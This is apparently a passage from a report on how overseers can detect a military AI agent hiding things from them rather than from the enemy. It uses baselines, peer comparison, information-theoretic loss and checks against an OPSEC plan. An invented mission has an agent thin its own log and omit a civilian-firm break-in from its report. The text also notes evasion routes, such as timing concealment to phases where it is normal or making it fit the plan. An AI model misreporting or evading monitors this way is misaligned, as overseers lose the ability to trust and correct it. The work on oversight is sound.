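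One fix is to compare each session only with others of the same type. Naagarajan and Streif's results show why this can help. Failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones in the airline tasks, but slightly shorter in the retail tasks. A detector that flagged long runs would therefore have worked on the airline tasks but done worse than guessing on the retail tasks.

An overseer could likewise keep a baseline for each type of mission or mission phase. In the 10,000-session example, suppose the work calls for log suppression in 6,000 sessions, mostly when an agent is leaving a host. In the other 4,000, the work doesn't call for it, and it appears in only 1% of innocent sessions. If misconduct is equally common in both groups, four of the ten bad sessions fall among the 4,000. An overseer who watches only those sessions gets about 43 alerts, of which about three, or 7%, are real, which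 is more than 50 times better than 0.13%.

However, the overseer learns almost nothing about the other 6,000 sessions, which contain six of the bad ones. An agent that wanted to hide something could wait for a phase in which hiding is normal. The overseer would also have to learn the phase from a source other than the agent, because an agent that decided when a phase had begun could choose which baseline its overseers applied.

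Splitting the records also leaves less evidence for each baseline. Ten mission types with five phases each would divide the 10,000 sessions into 50 groups of 200. Suppose an overseer sees no log suppression in 200 innocent sessions. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. If log suppression appears in 80% of bad sessions, the likelihood ratio could be as low as 53. With only 30 innocent sessions, the true rate could be almost 10% and the ratio as low as 8. The Army has not said how many offensive missions it expects its agents to run, but a rare type of mission may not provide even 30 sessions.

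A small sample at first misled Naagarajan and Streif, who saw their detector's performance collapse when they used a baseline from one type of task on the other. With more data the collapse mostly disappeared, and they traced it to a tiny set of trusted retail runs. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports that a detector raised false alarms about 90% of the time when it compared samples of one size with a reference built for another.

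The overseer may not have long to collect a larger sample, either. Naagarajan and Streif found that a baseline stops working when the agent changes, and Ma and colleagues argue that records go out of date as the underlying models change. In their tests, the score of one AI-based detector varied by almost 0.38 depending on which model ran the agents. Task Force Lexington retrains its agents when necessary, and each retraining might force the overseer to start collecting again.

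More baselines also mean more comparisons, each of which can raise a false alarm. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) examined this in monitors for ordinary machine-learning systems, where small error rates add up because the monitors check many features repeatedly. If an overseer checked 20 features every hour, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm a day would be 38%, assuming independent checks. Singh found that correcting for repeated checks reduces false alarms but often makes the monitor miss more real changes.

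### Comparing agents with one another

An overseer without a long history for one agent can compare it with others doing the same job. Task Force Lexington's agents are each trained for a particular job, so an overseer could group them that way. If nine exploitation analysts on similar missions keep detailed logs and a tenth does not, the overseer can start by examining the tenth.

Several research groups have adapted this idea for agents that work together. They represent the agents and their messages as a graph and look for agents that do not fit. *BlindGuard* (2025) is designed to find malicious agents this way without labelled examples of attacks. Results for graph methods vary widely. In Ma and colleagues' tests, one scored 0.70, the best of the detectors trained only on normal behavior, while another scored 0.42, slightly worse than guessing.

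*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes graph anomaly detection as a search for patterns that deviate from the majority. That makes sense if an adversary has captured only one agent, but less sense if the fault lies in the model, because every agent built on that model may share it. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the unauthorized message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a comparison with the majority would have flagged the agents that didn't join.

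Agents built on different models would be less likely to share a fault. But Ma and colleagues found that each model has its own pattern of errors, so an overseer comparing the agents would also pick up many harmless differences. Agents may also cooperate to hide something. *SentinelAgent* (2025) tries to detect collusion by modeling the whole web of interactions between agents, which requires a record of those interactions. None of these methods helps much with a lone agent in an enemy network, because that agent may have no peer on a comparable target.

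### Accumulating weak evidence

Overseers can also keep watching the same agent, since a weak sign may become convincing if they see it often enough. Suppose one agent in 1,000 persistently hides things from its overseers. Such an agent suppresses logs in 80% of its sessions, while a well-behaved agent does so in 60%. Each session with log suppression multiplies the odds that the agent is hiding things from its overseers by 1.33, and each session without it halves them. If the agent is in fact doing so, the odds would take about 75 sessions on average to reach even. If hiding were unusual, at the rates in the table, a single session with log suppression would bring the odds almost to even.

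A simulation in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on AI agents in finance, gives some support to watching for gradual change. Simulated agents chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. A monitor that compared the whole mix of actions with the expected mix gave a median of 65 steps' warning before a violation, while one that counted only prohibited actions gave 12. However, the researchers designed the agents so that their harmless actions shifted first, and both monitors saw 400 decisions at every step. Collecting 400 decisions from an agent that sends home a few short reports could take a very long time.

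The estimate of 75 sessions also assumes that each session provides independent evidence. If a well-behaved agent gets more missions that call for log suppression than other agents do, it will repeatedly look suspicious for the same innocent reason, and the overseer will become more confident of the wrong answer. Separate baselines for each mission type would help, but each would have a smaller sample.

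Overseers can at least avoid drastic action while the evidence builds. *Recursive Governance* proposes that a departure from normal should first lead to human review, and overseers should isolate an agent only if the departure is very large or persists. Review would still take a lot of time if thousands of sessions qualified for it.

Collecting more reports helps expose concealment only if the concealment recurs. In the logistics mission, the agent omitted a single break-in from a single final report. Seventy-four more reports from the same agent might all be honest, and they would make the overseer more inclined to trust the dishonest one.

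## Which observer loses information when an agent hides something

When an agent hides something, its overseers can ask who loses information. In the logistics mission, a detector that looked only for hiding would flag both the encrypted reports and the thinned log on the command server. But the encryption keeps information from the adversary and not the operator, while the thinned log normally keeps it from the operator and not the adversary. An agent may need to encrypt its reports every day, but it rarely has a military reason to hide something that only its own side can see.

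### Who can see what

A channel is any route by which an observer can learn what the agent did, such as a log, a report, network traffic or a computer's memory. Before a mission, the overseers can list the channels and work out who will have access to each. For the logistics mission, the list might look like this:

| Channel | Adversary | Operator | Friendly network defenders | Inspectors, afterwards |
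|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's host | Everything left on it | Only what the agent sends home | Nothing | Everything left on it, if they recover the machine |
| Traffic inside the adversary's network | All of it, if the adversary records it | Only what the agent sends home | Nothing | Only recordings that somebody captured |
| Encrypted link to the command server | Timing and size | Full content | Timing and size | Full content, if somebody kept it |
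| Log on the command server | Nothing, barring a break-in | Everything logged | Nothing | Everything logged |
| Agent's final report | Nothing, barring a break-in | Full content | Nothing | Full content |
| Civilian firm's systems | Unknown | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever the firm agrees to share |

The adversary's column is the hardest to fill in. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have military planners try something similar by asking how the adversary collects intelligence, who its affiliates are, whether those affiliates share information, and which indicators the adversary can observe. The agent should not supply the answers, because if it could decide which channels the adversary can read, it could also decide which of its own omissions look legitimate.

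An observer's loss of information counts only if the observer was entitled to it, so it does not matter that network defenders cannot read the agent's reports.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose the agent did one of four things: it mapped the adversary's network, copied scheduling data, disabled the scheduling system or entered the civilian firm's network. If all four are equally likely, an observer needs two yes-or-no answers to find out which it was, so the observer is missing 2 bits of information. Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty an observation removes:

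I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

X is what the agent did and Y is what the observer sees. H(X) is the observer's uncertainty about X before seeing Y, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A log of every command removes all the uncertainty, so it gives the observer 2 bits of information. A log that narrows the four activities down to two gives 1 bit, and a log that shows only that the agent was active gives none. If an observation always leaves the observer 70% sure of one activity, with 10% on each of the others, it gives about 0.64 bits.

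The cost of hiding something from a particular observer is then a subtraction:

loss = I(X; what the observer would have seen) − I(X; what the observer did see)

If the agent reduces the detail of the server log so that it shows only that the agent was active, the operator loses 2 bits of information. The adversary loses none, because it could not read the log before. If the agent encrypts reports that the adversary would otherwise have intercepted and read, the adversary loses 2 bits and the operator loses none.

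In *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) use H(X | Y) to measure how well a system hides a secret. They look for behavior that keeps the observer as uncertain as possible while still completing the task, and they assume the observer knows how the system chooses its actions. They also prove that a system that uses its own past can hide a secret better than one that responds only to its present state. This gives overseers a reason to examine whole sessions as well as individual actions.

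Scoring each of the agent's actions separately can also fail for a simpler reason, which is that inspectors may have several sources for the same fact. Suppose they could learn about the break-in at the civilian firm from the traces on the adversary's host, the detailed server log or an honest final report. They could still learn about it if the agent removed any one of these, but not if it removed all three. An overseer who scored each removal as if the other two sources were intact would find no loss of information from any of them.

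Mutual information is also an average, so a rare event hardly affects it. Suppose the final report describes a session with a break-in as if the agent had only disabled the scheduling system. If the four possible activities are equally likely, the operator loses 0.5 bits. If the operator had instead given a break-in a 1-in-1,000 chance and the other three activities equal chances, the loss would be about 0.01 bits, but the commander still wouldn't know there was a firm to warn. Overseers therefore need to weight activities by how much they matter, and treating the four as equally likely is a crude way to do that.

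### Planning for a friend and an enemy at once

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) studies how an agent can make its goal clear to a cooperative observer while obscuring it from an adversarial one. The paper calls this the mixed-observer controlled observability planning problem.

The planner takes as input a starting state, the available actions, the true goal and a set of candidate goals that the observers consider possible. It also takes each observer's initial beliefs and a sensor model, which gives the signal the observer receives after each action. Several actions can produce the same signal. After each signal, an observer rules out the states that don't fit it, and the planner tracks what both observers still consider possible.

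In the paper's example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Factories A and B have two packages each, which makes six possible pairs. The friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from but cannot distinguish between packages from the same factory. The adversary cannot distinguish between any of the packages. If the truck loads both packages from factory A, the friend knows exactly which pair it has, while the adversary still has six possibilities.

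Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by its goal difference:

(goals the adversary still considers possible − goals the friend still considers possible) / (number of candidate goals − 1)

The plan with both packages from factory A scores (6 − 1) / 5 = 1, the best possible score. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs and the score drops to 0.4. The adversary learns nothing from either plan. If all six pairs are equally likely, the friend learns about 2.6 bits from the first plan and 0.6 bits from the second.

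They built two planners. One finds the highest-scoring plan of a given length. The other is faster and accepts any plan that leaves the adversary with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j. If the remaining goals are equally likely, the adversary can identify the true one with a probability of at most 1/k, and the friend with a probability of at least 1/j.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the planners on 30 random problems in each of six domains. In the three simpler domains, the optimal planner scored best and a planner that ignored the observers scored worst. The optimal planner did not run on the three harder domains, which involved stacking blocks and delivering goods. The faster planner averaged between 0.24 and 0.36 in those domains with five candidate goals, which means the friend could typically rule out only one to one and a half more goals than the enemy. This planner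 stops once it has met its minimum requirements, so its scores are not the best possible. It still did better than the same researchers' earlier methods, introduced in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018), which considered only the friend or only the enemy.

The approach assumes that the agent knows what both observers can see and what they already believe. The observers must also have different sensor models because, as Kulkarni and colleagues point out, there is otherwise nothing to balance. Finally, the agent has to want to inform its friend, and the overseers of a military agent are trying to find out whether it does.

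They can still use the score as a test after a mission, by looking for another plan that would have reached the same target and hidden just as much from the adversary, but told them more. If one existed, the agent needs a reason for not choosing it. The comparison is easy for the server log, because the agent could have left the log alone and done everything else the same way. It could be impractical for a long mission. The 2018 paper proves that even with one observer, deciding whether a suitable plan exists can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

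An adversary that captures the agent's software may be able to run the planner with each candidate goal and see which one reproduces the behavior it observed. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) suggests choosing a decoy goal at random and planning for that, while making sure that the signals also fit a plan for the true goal. If the goals are independent, even an adversary with unlimited computing power then has no better than a 1/k chance of identifying the true one. The overseers' list of the adversary's channels therefore has to include any copies of the agent the adversary may have.

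### When both sides see the same thing

The question of who lost information has no useful answer if the overseer sees nothing that the adversary lacks. Call everything the adversary sees A and everything the overseer sees O, and suppose that anyone who had A could work out O from it. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then applies:

I(X; O) ≤ I(X; A)

The overseer cannot learn more about what the agent did than the adversary can. To prove it, count the information that A and O give together, first starting with A and then starting with O:

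I(X; A, O) = I(X; A) + I(X; O | A)

I(X; A, O) = I(X; O) + I(X; A | O)

The term I(X; O | A) is what O adds for somebody who already has A. That person could have worked out O anyway, so the term is zero. The two right-hand sides are equal, which leaves:

I(X; A) = I(X; O) + I(X; A | O)

Mutual information is never negative, so I(X; A) must be at least as large as I(X; O).

If the agent's concealment cuts the adversary's information from 2 bits to 0.5, an overseer in this position also has at most 0.5 bits. This is true whether the agent is hiding from the enemy or from its overseer. The limit applies to each fact separately, so the agent could in principle hide its target and still reveal that it had broken a rule, but then the adversary could find out about the broken rule too.

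To do better, the overseer needs a channel or a key that the adversary lacks. Suppose the four activities are numbered 0 to 3. The agent adds a secret random key from 0 to 3 to its activity's number and sends the remainder after dividing by 4. An adversary who intercepts a 3 learns nothing about the activity, because each activity was equally likely to produce it. An operator who knows the key can reverse the addition and recover the full 2 bits. Both see the same message, but the operator also has the key, which nobody could work out from what the adversary sees.

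Most real encryption uses keys much shorter than the messages, and an adversary with unlimited computing power could try them all. Much of such a message therefore counts as already revealed when measured by mutual information. Overseers should instead count only what an observer could realistically work out.

The operator also has to hold the key. If the agent chooses a key and keeps it, the operator is no better off than the adversary. Friendly network defenders are in that position either way, because they have no key. A prearranged signal can also work like a key. Kulkarni and colleagues mention actions that an agent could make more meaningful to its allies than to its adversaries.

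In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) simulated robots watched by friendly and hostile observers, each of whom could see only part of the floor. They measured legibility, which is how confidently an observer would guess the robot's destination, giving more weight to the early part of the robot's path. When the two observers' views partly overlapped, the planner found a path that stayed entirely out of the hostile observer's view. The path's legibility to the friendly observer was 0.540, compared with 0.438 for a straight line.

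In another scene, the friendly observer saw only part of what the hostile one saw. The planner gave the friend four times as much weight as the enemy but still moved slightly toward a false destination. Legibility fell from 0.442 to 0.400 for the enemy and from 0.431 to 0.390 for the friend, so both lost about the same amount. These were a few simple scenes with fixed views that the planner knew in advance, and legibility is not the same as mutual information. But the results fit the theorem, since legibility was never higher for the friend than for the enemy.

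### Opacity and its opposite

Control engineers have worked on a stricter version of this problem for about two decades. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) reviews their work on systems that move between distinct states as events occur. Such a system is opaque if an intruder who sees only some of the events can never be certain that the system is, was or will be in a secret state. Every secret sequence of events must have an innocent counterpart that looks the same to the intruder. In the logistics mission, for example, everything the agent does would have to look to the adversary like something the maintenance contractor might have done.

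The opposite property is diagnosability, which means that an observer can always detect a fault within a limited time after it occurs. The overseers of a military agent want the mission to be opaque to the adversary and any misconduct to be diagnosable from their own channels.

*Planning with Probabilistic Opacity and Transparency* (Udupa and Fu, 2024) defines a run of a system as transparent if the observer can tell whether the secret is true, and as opaque otherwise. The probabilities of transparency and opacity therefore add up to 1. If the overseer and the adversary have the same view, making a run opaque to the adversary also makes it opaque to the overseer.

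In the logistics mission, the adversary sees its own host and the overseers see the command server, so each sees something the other doesn't. Yin calls such views incomparable. Researchers have tried for nearly twenty years to learn whether any procedure can always determine if a controller could keep a system opaque under those conditions. Most positive results require the controller and the intruder to see the same things, or one of them to see strictly more. Separate channels make it possible to hide from the enemy and stay open to the overseer, but there is no general method for designing an agent that is sure to do both.

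The answer also depends on what the adversary knows about the agent's rules. Suppose the agent's controller forbids it to touch hospital systems. An adversary who does not know the rule may accept an innocent explanation that involves a hospital, but one who knows it can reject that explanation. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) examines an intermediate case, where the intruder does not know the controller's design but overhears its decisions while the system runs. Orders sent to a military agent could reveal its rules in the same way, so they belong on the list of channels too.

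Opacity is all-or-nothing. A secret counts as hidden if the adversary's observations have one innocent explanation, however unlikely, whereas a measure in bits can reflect that the adversary has become 90% sure. Proving opacity also requires an exact model of what the system can do, and nobody has one for an agent built around a language model.

### What the adversary already knows

When military planners analyze a threat, they ask what critical information the adversary already has about the operation, or, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff also put it, what information it is too late to protect. Overseers can ask the same question about anything an agent has hidden. If the adversary already knows a fact, the agent cannot justify hiding it by claiming that the adversary had to be kept from learning it.

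The calculation is the same as before, except that it starts from what the adversary already knows. If the adversary has no uncertainty left about a fact, its loss is zero however carefully the agent hides it. When the scheduling system goes down, for instance, the adversary's staff will soon notice that they cannot schedule deliveries. An agent that then declined to tell its commander that the system was down, because the enemy might be listening, would be protecting something the enemy could see on its own screens. (The question is not peculiar to AI, since officials have sometimes withheld from their own side what the enemy already knew.)

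The question of which observer loses information has to be about a specific fact, though. The adversary may know that the system has failed without knowing that somebody attacked it, who did it or how they got in. The agent could have a good reason to hide any of those. The Joint Chiefs want security measures to continue after an operation partly because third parties and future adversaries may still learn from it.

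An adversary may also suspect a fact without knowing it. One who thinks there is an even chance of an intruder gains a full bit of information from a transmission that proves there is one. A technician who has noticed something odd may not have told the adversary's intelligence service. The Joint Chiefs have planners ask whether an adversary could analyze information and act on it in time, which is a reasonable question to put to an agent that claims a fact was still worth protecting.

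### The six actions

The table below applies these tests to the six actions in the logistics mission. Unless otherwise noted, the losses refer to the four equally likely activities, and each row covers only the channel that the action affected.

| Action | Adversary loses | Operator and inspectors lose | What the effect suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends encrypted, irregular bursts | 2 bits | Nothing | Mission-directed |
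| Removes traces from the adversary's host | 2 bits | Up to 2 bits, if they could have recovered the machine | Dual-effect |
| Uses an approved cover identity | Up to 2 bits | Nothing, if they know the cover | Mission-directed |
| Lowers the detail of its own server's log | Nothing, barring a break-in | 2 bits | Monitor-directed |
| Delays a report | Up to 1 bit, about whether an agent is present | 2 bits until the report arrives | Dual-effect if the adversary was listening, monitor-directed if not |
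| Leaves the civilian firm out of its final report | Nothing, barring a break-in | 0.5 bits | Monitor-directed |

Knowing about the cover identity is like having the key in the encryption example. The adversary's records attribute the agent's actions to a maintenance contractor, and an inspector who knows about the cover can tell that the agent took them. An inspector who didn't know about it would be as misled as the adversary.

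The delayed report shows why overseers have to choose the right fact to measure. The adversary cannot read the report, so delaying it does not hide which of the four activities took place. But the transmission might reveal that there is an agent in the network. If the adversary thought an agent was as likely to be present as absent, preventing that discovery would deny it 1 bit. The delay did so only if someone was listening, and the operator would need evidence of that from a source other than the agent.

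A search for losses that affect only the overseer would pick out the thinned log and the incomplete report. The log could have an innocent explanation, such as a full disk. With a sealed log, the agent could still add entries, but it at least could not read back, alter or delete old ones without detection. The incomplete report is harder to explain, because the agent had an encrypted link and could have mentioned the firm without telling the adversary anything.

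### What the signal is worth

Suppose an agent hides something on an overseer-only channel in 50% of sessions where it is hiding things from its monitor, and in 0.5% of ordinary sessions because of faults and misunderstandings. The likelihood ratio is then 100. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, 10 of them bad, the overseer would get 5 real alerts and about 50 false ones. About 9% of the alerts would be real, compared with 0.13% when the overseer looked for any log suppression in agents that did it routinely. At ten minutes per alert, a reviewer could check all 55 in a little over nine hours.

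The other five bad sessions would raise no alert. If one session in 100,000 were bad, only about one alert in 1,000 would be real.

These figures also assume that the overseers know what the adversary can see. If they mistakenly thought that the adversary couldn't read some shared channels, they would flag agents for legitimate concealment. If that raised the alert rate in ordinary sessions from 0.5% to 5%, only 1% of the alerts would be real. If they instead thought that the adversary could read a channel it couldn't, they would excuse an agent for hiding things there.

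Sometimes overseers will know only the probability that the adversary has broken into the command server. If it is 10%, thinning the log denies the adversary 0.2 bits on average and the operator 2 bits. That is a poor trade, but it might be worth making if the log contained the identity of a human source. An agent might also have real evidence of a break-in that its overseers had not seen. Its claim would be much easier to believe if it told them over another channel and asked before changing the log.

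Even a perfect list of channels would show only the effect of an action, not why the agent took it. An agent that deprives only its overseer of information may be malfunctioning, while one that wants to deceive its overseer can avoid the overseer-only channels and hide information in channels the adversary also watches. In the logistics mission, removing the traces from the host deprives the same people of the same information whether the agent did it to protect the mission or to cover up the break-in at the civilian firm.

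## Checking each concealment action against an approved operations security plan

Even when overseers cannot tell why an agent removed its traces from an enemy computer, they can find out whether anyone approved the removal. In a US military operation, they can check the operations security (OPSEC) plan, the part of the orders that lists critical information and the measures for protecting it. A person or program compares each thing the agent hid with the plan and examines anything the plan does not cover.

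This check needs no record of how the agent normally behaves, so it can work where anomaly detection has no baseline. It depends instead on how good the plan is and who wrote it.

### What the five steps leave on paper

The Joint Chiefs of Staff put the operations security (OPSEC) plan in a tab of the operation's orders and supply an outline for it. Each of the five steps of the OPSEC process adds to that tab.

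The Department of Defense's *DoD Operations Security (OPSEC) Program Manual* (2008) advises planners to identify critical information by asking what an adversary would want to know about the mission. Under the manual, the commander or director approves the resulting critical information list. In the invented logistics mission, the list might contain the agent's presence, who sent it, how it got in, and its target, the scheduling system. The Joint Chiefs' outline calls for a list by phase, because a fact that is critical early, such as the target, may need no protection later.

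Threat analysis describes the adversary's collectors, the people and systems that gather information for it. Planners also record how long intelligence takes to reach the adversary's decision makers. The logistics plan might list a team that watches network traffic, administrators who read access logs, and investigators who examine computers after a break-in.

Vulnerability analysis checks each piece of critical information against the adversary's collectors. A vulnerability exists if the adversary can collect the information, interpret it correctly and act on it in time. For example, the traffic team might notice the agent's transmissions, and the investigators might find its files.

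Risk assessment produces a list of countermeasures to use and, ideally, a list of risks the commander has accepted. The Joint Chiefs require the commander to approve a decision not to use a countermeasure. A checker can use those decisions to identify when an agent has overruled the commander by hiding something the commander chose to leave exposed. Hiding it may also spoil a deception, since deception planners sometimes want the adversary to see a particular indicator.

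In the last step, the command applies the countermeasures. In the outline, planners list specific measures by phase, name who is responsible for each, and describe how the command will monitor whether they work.

The 2016 doctrine may no longer be current. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, lists a publication called *Joint Operations Security* under a new number and omits the old one. The new publication is not open to the public, so outsiders cannot tell whether its sample plan differs.

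### Who has to approve what

In the 2016 edition of their OPSEC publication, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require "appropriate authorities and coordination" before OPSEC personnel implement any countermeasure. The corresponding passage in the 2012 edition has no such requirement, and it lists cover as a countermeasure where the 2016 passage lists encryption. Cover needs its own approved plan, so a checker should not accept a general OPSEC plan as permission for a false identity.

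OPSEC is also separate from deception, which the Joint Chiefs do not authorize OPSEC planners to conduct. An agent that removes its own entries from an enemy log may be carrying out an approved OPSEC measure, but permission to remove traces does not cover adding false entries that point to a careless technician.

The plan also has to address when measures end. The Joint Chiefs want this mainly so that future adversaries do not learn how to defeat the measures, but an end date also helps the overseer, because an agent still suppressing logs a week after its permission expired can no longer cite the plan as justification. The outline has paragraphs for naming who can start and stop the measures and who oversees them, and the plan could name the agent's checker there.

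### How the check works

For each concealment action, the agent or the software around it records six things, most of which correspond to headings in the Joint Chiefs' outline.

| The record names | Where the plan covers it | Example: removing traces from a host |
|---|---|---|
| Critical information protected | Critical information | The agent's presence and methods |
| Adversary collector defeated | Enemy intelligence capabilities | Investigators who examine the host |
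| Approved measure | Tasks | Removing the agent's own files and log entries |
| Time window | Tasks by phase, guidance on termination | On leaving the host, once the operator confirms receiving a copy of the agent's log |
| Channel | No heading of its own | Named hosts in the adversary's network |
| Authority | Approval, authority and oversight | The mission commander |

The outline is about what an adversary might learn and has no heading for the channel. An overseer also needs to know which friendly monitors rely on that same channel, so planners would have to add this information themselves.

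The checker then works through three questions:

1. Could one of the adversary's collectors have learned some critical information through this channel? If not, the action has no link to any adversary.
2. Does the plan approve this kind of measure? If not, the action is unlisted but arguable.
3. Did the agent stay within the approved time, channel and authority? If so, the action is a match. If not, it is a match outside its limits.

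A concealment action that matches the plan raises no alert, but somebody should review a random sample of these actions, because an agent that knows the plan could make its worst concealment fit it.

When an action matches the plan but exceeds its limits, the operator tells the agent to stay within them and finds out what information the overseers lost. An encrypted transmission sent ten minutes after the window closed probably needs only a note. Erasing a host that the plan does not name is more serious because nobody can undo it. In that case, the operator should withdraw the agent's permission to erase anything until the reason for the erasure is clear.

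If an action is not listed in the plan but is arguably justified, it goes to someone with authority to amend the plan. That person first checks the accepted risks, in case the commander has already considered and rejected the measure. Any new approval should apply only from then on, and the original action should stay on the record as unapproved, so that an agent cannot hide things first and get permission later.

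If an action has no link to any adversary, the checker preserves any remaining records, stops the agent from repeating the action and tells someone outside the operator's team, such as an inspector. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5205.02E* (2012) directs OPSEC countermeasures at adversaries and potential adversaries, so it does not support hiding things from a friendly monitor. The action may still have an innocent explanation, such as a full disk.

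The question about collectors is needed because nearly anything could count as critical information. The Department of Defense includes information that would give an adversary a political or diplomatic advantage. Proof that a US agent had broken into a civilian firm would do that, so planners could reasonably put the break-in on the list. That might justify keeping it out of the newspapers, but not out of an encrypted report to the commander, because none of the adversary's collectors could read that report.

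### The six actions against the plan

Suppose the logistics plan approves encrypted, irregular reports throughout the mission and the removal of traces under the conditions in the table above. A separate cover plan lets the agent pose as the maintenance contractor to the adversary's systems, and no other concealment is approved.

| Action | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends encrypted, irregular bursts | Match | The plan approves them against the team that watches traffic |
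| Removes traces from the adversary's host | Match if the operator had confirmed receiving the log, otherwise outside its limits | The plan names the host but sets a condition |
| Uses an approved cover identity | Match | The cover plan permits it toward the adversary's systems |
| Lowers the detail of its own server's log | No link to any adversary | None of the collectors in the plan can read the server |
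| Delays a report | Unlisted but arguable | The traffic team could detect a transmission, but nobody approved delays |
| Leaves the civilian firm out of its final report | No link to any adversary | None of the collectors in the plan can read the report |

The agent might defend the thinned log by claiming that the adversary broke into the command server. The plan names no collector with access to that server, so the result of the check stands unless the intelligence staff can confirm the break-in. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call for a new threat analysis when planners learn something new about the adversary's intelligence collection, which could change the plan.

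Cases like the delayed report should be used to improve the plan. After the mission, the commander might amend it to allow delays of up to six hours whenever the intelligence staff warn of interception. If the agent then delayed a report for nine hours, its overseers could see that it had exceeded its permission without first determining whether the enemy was listening.

When the agent removes its traces, the copy of the log protects the overseers only to the extent that it is accurate. The agent wrote the log and could have left the civilian firm out of it too. The match with the plan shows that the agent had permission to remove its traces, but the agent may have wanted to remove them for a reason nobody considered when approving the plan.

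The omission from the final report is the worst case for the check, because the agent makes no record of it and the checker can compare an action with the plan only after somebody notices the action. If the civilian firm complained, the checker could immediately see from the plan that nobody had approved the omission.

### Earlier systems that checked behavior against a specification

Computer security researchers have used this kind of comparison since the 1990s. In specification-based intrusion detection, a person writes down what a program should do, and a monitor raises an alert when the program does something else. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt (1997), in *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in Distributed Systems*, applied this method to Unix programs that run with special privileges. An attacker who took over such a program would usually have to make it do something outside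 its specification, so the monitor could catch attacks nobody had seen before. The monitor also needed no baseline and didn't raise an alert merely because a legitimate action was rare.

The drawback is that somebody has to write the specification. *Specification-Based Anomaly Detection* (Sekar et al., 2002) reduced this work by combining the two approaches. People described the states that a network protocol could pass through, and the detector learned from data how often each change of state normally occurred. An overseer could similarly use an OPSEC plan to define when an agent may remove traces, and past missions to learn how often agents usually do. The overseer would then notice an agent that used an approved measure ten times as often as its peers, even though every use matched the plan.

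*Purpose Control* (Petković, Prandi and Zannone, 2011) comes closer to the military problem, although it deals with personal data. A hospital may allow a doctor to open a patient's record for treatment but not to find candidates for a clinical trial. The access looks the same in both cases. The method describes each purpose as a process with ordered steps, then replays the audit trail to check whether it could be a valid run of the claimed process. If a doctor opens hundreds of records without carrying out any other step of treatment, the trail does not match the treatment process.

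In the logistics mission, the method would treat leaving a host as a process in which the agent finishes its work there, sends its log, receives confirmation, removes its traces and leaves. An agent that removed its traces halfway through the work would not follow this process, even if the plan permitted removal on that host. But the method infers purpose from conduct, so an agent that followed every step and also wanted to destroy evidence of the break-in would produce a valid trail.

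### Enforcing rules while an agent runs

More recent systems enforce written rules on language-model agents before each action takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions to check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule for the logistics agent could trigger when the agent tries to delete a log entry. It would stop the agent if the host was missing from the approved list or the operator had not yet confirmed receiving the log.

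Wang and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and it prepared 422 programs, of which their rules flagged 333. In two categories, the programs did not contain the fault that the instructions asked for, so the rules had nothing to catch. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers also reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless.

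The rules prevented an agent controlling a robot from taking any hazardous action in ten categories. Without them, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. With the rules, its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. An automated driving system obeyed the traffic laws in every scenario tested. The checks took milliseconds.

These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so they show that rules can stop dangers somebody has foreseen. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules instead, the rules stopped about 87% of the risky code, prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios, and caught only 71% of the robot's hazards. These tests also didn't involve concealment. A rule can recognize a deletion command fairly easily, but checking the deletion against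 a plan also requires knowing who could have read the file.

Another system, *Progent* (2025), restricts an agent to the tool calls (commands to other software) that it needs for its task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent covers only tool calls, not an agent's text outputs. Such a system could stop the logistics agent from changing the log settings on the command server, but it would not detect that the final report left out the civilian firm.

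AgentSpec can also apply a rule when an agent finishes its task, which offers a partial answer. A rule could hold back the final report until it accounted for every system the agent had contacted. To check this, the rule would need a list of those systems from a source the agent could not edit, and there may be no such source on an enemy network.

### A process is not a set of rules

Someone who knows the doctrine could object that the check misreads it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe OPSEC as a process of analysis, planning and execution that planners can apply to any operation, and state that it "is not a collection of specific rules and instructions". Planners apply it continuously, so a checker who compares an agent's actions with last month's list may condemn an action that good analysis would recommend today.

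The best reply is that the process produces decisions, and the checker only has to determine whether the agent acted within them. The Joint Chiefs already expect some checking of this sort in their doctrine, which has OPSEC personnel set measures of performance to show whether units are carrying out the countermeasures properly. Their examples concern people, such as the share who have completed training or the number of units that inspect their trash for sensitive papers. Comparing each of an agent's actions with the plan would go much further, but it would serve the same purpose.

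The checker must use the version of the plan that was in force when the agent acted. This requires keeping old versions, with the time of each change and the name of whoever approved it. If planners revise the plan often and the agent is out of contact, the agent may be following a version its commander has replaced. In that case, the checker should judge the agent by the last version it received and treat the outdated instructions as the command's responsibility.

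### Broad plans

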